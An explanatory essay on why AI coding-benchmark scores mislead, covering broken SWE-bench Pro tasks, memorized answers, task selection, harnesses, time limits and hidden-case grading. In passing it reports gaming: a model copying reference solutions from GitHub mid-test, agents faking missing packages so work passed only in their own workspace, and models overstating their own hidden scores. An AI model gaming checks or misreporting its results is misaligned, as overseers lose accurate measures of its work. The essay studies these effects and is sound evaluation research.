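OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to other developers in February 2026 and retracted the recommendation in July. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher then reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

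One broken task asks for code that writes a table of contents. The description shows an example line that starts with one space, but the hidden test requires two, so an agent that copies the example exactly will fail.

Other faults help the agent, such as "low-coverage tests", which can pass an incomplete change. The engineers most often chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agent review found it in 4.1%.

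Models must have passed some of the "broken" tasks, whether through weak tests, good guesses or prior knowledge of the answer. The best pass rate had already reached 80.3%, and it could not have exceeded about 73% if every broken task were impossible.

Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, has since repaired it. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to 391 tasks and the removal of 89 others, which leaves 642. The 480 tasks changed or removed make up 66% of the original set, but that figure overstates how many had misleading instructions or bad tests. For 223 of them, the only specific change was to the grading files, for example to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole test suite. The most common fault in the tasks themselves, found in 141 of them, was that the tests enforced a requirement the instructions never mentioned.

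In one of these, the agent has to make a security scanner list the applications installed on a Mac. To pass the test when the scanner can't read an application's name, it must report "Sample" for a folder called "Sample.app". The original instructions didn't mention dropping ".app", and every system tested with them failed. After the researchers added that detail, all five systems they tried solved the task.

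GPT-6 Astra completed 96.9% of the repaired benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 led with 99.4%. The repairs can't be credited with the whole rise from 80.3%, because the models had also changed.

The repairs may also have made some tasks easier than they should be. When instructions and tests disagree, either can be changed. Buchanan and colleagues more often loosened the test, because an instruction that states what the test expects gives away part of the solution. Dan and colleagues edited the instructions and discarded tasks whose tests were at fault, because a looser test measures something different. For the sports club's export, the first approach would mean a test that accepts any sensible button label, and the second would mean a ticket that specifies "Export CSV". The choice makes little difference for a label, but under the second approach the ticket would also have to mention the filter,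 which the treasurer's agent should have worked out from the code.

An outside comparison suggests that the tests changed little. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) used 80 of the original tasks, nine of which are not in the new version. On 68 of the remaining 71, the original reference solution gets the same result on the old and new tests. For the other three, the new version has a rewritten reference solution and extra tests that the old solution fails. This conflicts with Dan and colleagues' statement that they changed no reference solution, perhaps because the two teams looked at different releases.

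These rates suggest how far faulty tasks could shift GPT-6 Astra's 26.4% on the Alibaba team's benchmark. If faults made 30% of the 273 tasks impossible, Astra completed 72 of the 191 sound tasks, or 38%. If instead 9.4% of the tasks had weak tests and Astra passed every one of those tasks with incomplete work, its true completion rate would be 17%. Both cases are extreme, and Astra completes less than half of the tasks in each.

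### Access to the answers raises scores

When a task comes from public code, the agent may be able to look up the solution during the test. Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of them. The other 114 had added almost 16 percentage points to its score on the original 731 tasks.

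The repaired benchmark therefore lets the agent's workspace connect only to the model. It also grades each change in a fresh copy of the project. Some agents that couldn't download a missing software package had made a fake one outside the files they submitted. Their changes passed in the agents' workspaces but failed in the fresh copy.

Cutting the connection doesn't remove what a model learned in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5 questioned three other models about the benchmark's tasks over up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced details of its description and fix.

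This shows that the models had been trained on some of the answers, but not how much that helped them. A better indication of the effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the test requires a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description doesn't clearly ask for. The model recalled during the task that a later version of Django had introduced a parameter with that name. If prior exposure explains all 31 successes, it added about six percentage points to the model's score on the 500 tasks.

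Later results raise the same suspicion. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks. If all of those were impossible, no model could score above 84%. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* reports 89.4% for Claude Opus 5.5, so that model must have passed at least about 29 of the faulty tasks. Memory could explain this, but a capable model might also guess what a project's developers would have done.

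OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of exposure in SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix. Dan and colleagues still list memorization as a limitation of their repaired version, because its projects and fixes are older than the models. Any tasks the Alibaba team took from public projects could have the same problem, which would make Astra's 26.4% too high.

### Selecting tasks that models fail

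Benchmark builders often keep the tasks that current models fail, as the creators of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* and sudo L7 did. This lowers scores by design. In OWE-Bench, a set of 26 long engineering tasks, the selection rule is explicit. Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, measure each result r against a baseline b, the quality of the starting solution, and a ceiling c, an estimate of what current technology can achieve:

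score = (r − b) / (c − b)

Cole and colleagues limit the score to between 0 and 100%. They rejected a task in its current form if a leading agent averaged two-thirds or more over three attempts. They kept 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed the automated checks. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 54.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scores 44.2%. Cole and colleagues say these low scores partly reflect how they chose the tasks and don't describe typical engineering work.

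Selecting tasks that models have failed can also widen the gaps between their scores. Scale AI's repaired benchmark includes a "Hard" set of 51 tasks, chosen mainly because at least two of five families of models had failed them. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash by 96.9% to 94.9% on all 642 tasks, but by 90.2% to 58.8% on the Hard set. The two score about the same on the other 591 tasks, so the gap between them depends on how many of the hard tasks the benchmark includes.

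Scores also depend on which models are used to screen the tasks. If a model's failures help decide which tasks stay in, the benchmark is biased against that model. Some of those failures are bad luck, so the model will tend to do better on a second attempt at the same tasks. Cole and colleagues tried to spread the disadvantage by screening with four models from two companies, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

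### The harness can matter a lot or hardly at all

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on all 642 repaired tasks in three harnesses. One harness, mini-swe-agent, gives the model little more than a command line. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
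| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

For the two stronger models, the harness made almost no difference to the score, but both were so close to 100% that a better harness could not have raised their scores much. The harness did affect token use. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent as in Pi.

Tests with more room for improvement give mixed results. Wang and Zhang ran GPT-5.6 Luna on DeepSWE in two harnesses, and it solved 44.25% of the tasks in mini-swe-agent and 46.90% in OpenHands. That difference is small compared with the variation between runs, and OpenHands took more than twice as many steps and cost more than twice as much. On *Zero2Repo*, GPT-6 Astra completed three more tasks in Codex than in OpenCode, which suggests a larger effect, but the comparison covers only 17 tasks.

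On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. Most of that gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long per task. For GPT-5.4 mini, the extra time cut the gap from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mainly slowed the models down, which looked like lower ability under the standard time limit.

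A poor match between the harness and the test environment can also lower a score. The AI company Z.ai adapted the Terminal-Bench 2.0 environments to run properly with Claude Code, in one case by installing a program whose absence had made the agent crash. Buchanan and colleagues cite Z.ai's finding that these changes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

Runs that break down for reasons unrelated to the model's work can also affect a score. *PersonaCodeBench* counts them as failures, which lowers the score, and warns readers not to treat its results as failure rates for fully graded work alone. Buchanan and colleagues excluded runs that ended in infrastructure errors, about 27% of the total, from their analysis of why agents failed. If 5% of Astra's runs on the Alibaba team's benchmark had broken down and been counted as failures, its completion rate on the others would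 be 27.8%, so a few crashes can't explain much of the low score.

### The time limit can decide the winner

More than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. A longer time limit helps agents that would otherwise run out of time, but some models benefit much more than others.

Cole and colleagues tested the effect of time limits on their 26 tasks, which include speeding up database software and designing an electric aircraft. The full limits range from 4 to 18 hours. They ran six models at limits from 1/128 of the full time up to the full time, and all six scored higher with more time. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one-eighth of the full time. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable led by 10 points at the full limit.

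Astra works almost until the deadline, however long it has, and gains about 5 points each time the limit doubles. Fable stops after 82% to 88% of the allowed time, and its gains grow from about 2 points per doubling at the shortest limits to about 10 at the longest. If coding tasks follow the same pattern, lengthening a benchmark's time limit will shift the advantage from Astra to Fable.

A spending limit would change the ranking again. At the full time limit, Astra's attempts cost an average of $235 each, compared with $105 for Fable and $52 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Astra used tokens most efficiently, but its tokens were expensive. Sol scored highest at most budgets up to about $50.

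A longer time limit can raise a model's score even when the model doesn't use the extra time. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours instead of four and changed nothing else. Its score rose by 14 points on the aircraft design and by 7 on a storm-surge forecast, though most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours (38 of 48 on the aircraft and 40 of 48 on the forecast). Opus seems to plan its work around the deadline and so to have stopped too early when it was told it had four. GLM-5.3, by contrast, scored the same on the aircraft whether it was told it had eight hours or sixteen.

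### Grading on visible cases raises scores

Cole and colleagues graded the agents' work on both the test cases the agents could see and hidden ones. On the 21 tasks that allowed this comparison, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases. Grading on the visible cases would also have moved Gemini 4 Argon from eighth place to fifth.

The models' own predictions missed most of this drop. The researchers gave each model the logs of its own runs and asked it to predict the hidden scores. All fourteen predicted scores that were too high, by 21 points on average. On the software tasks, one attempt in seven passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden cases.

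On two tasks, the researchers gave finished runs another hour and told some of the agents to test every change on the visible cases before keeping it. Those agents were more cautious and more often resubmitted their work unchanged, but they scored no better than agents without that instruction, because the visible cases didn't cover what was wrong.

### The testers' own interests

Alibaba has a commercial interest in how coding models rank because its Qwen models compete with OpenAI's. Its researchers ranked a competitor's model first, so they are unlikely to have designed the test to make Alibaba win. Astra's first place therefore carries more weight than a first place for Qwen would have.

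Astra's lead doesn't entirely remove the concern that an Alibaba-led benchmark could favor Alibaba. A company can benefit from a test if its own model comes a close second, or if a rival it especially wants to beat does badly. If a Qwen model was among the ten, its lead over the models just below it deserves more scrutiny than Astra's lead over the field. The researchers could also favor a model unintentionally, for example by developing the tasks in a harness that suits it.

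Other testers have interests as well. Astra's widest lead in OpenAI's launch table was on OpenAI's own internal test. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that its o3 model often failed. Such an audit is better at finding tests that reject correct work than tests that accept bad work, so it will mostly uncover reasons why scores should be higher. But Scale AI's repairs support OpenAI's criticism of SWE-bench Pro, and Scale AI had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in its own benchmark.

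Changes made to a benchmark after the evaluation need particular care, even when they improve it. *Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for less common programming languages, removed 35 tasks after its evaluation and kept 202. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and two other models helped find the faults and improve the tests. A model that helps correct a test might favor solutions like its own. *Longtail-SWE* is releasing the original and corrected tasks, with full records of the agents' runs, so outsiders can check whether the changes favored any model.
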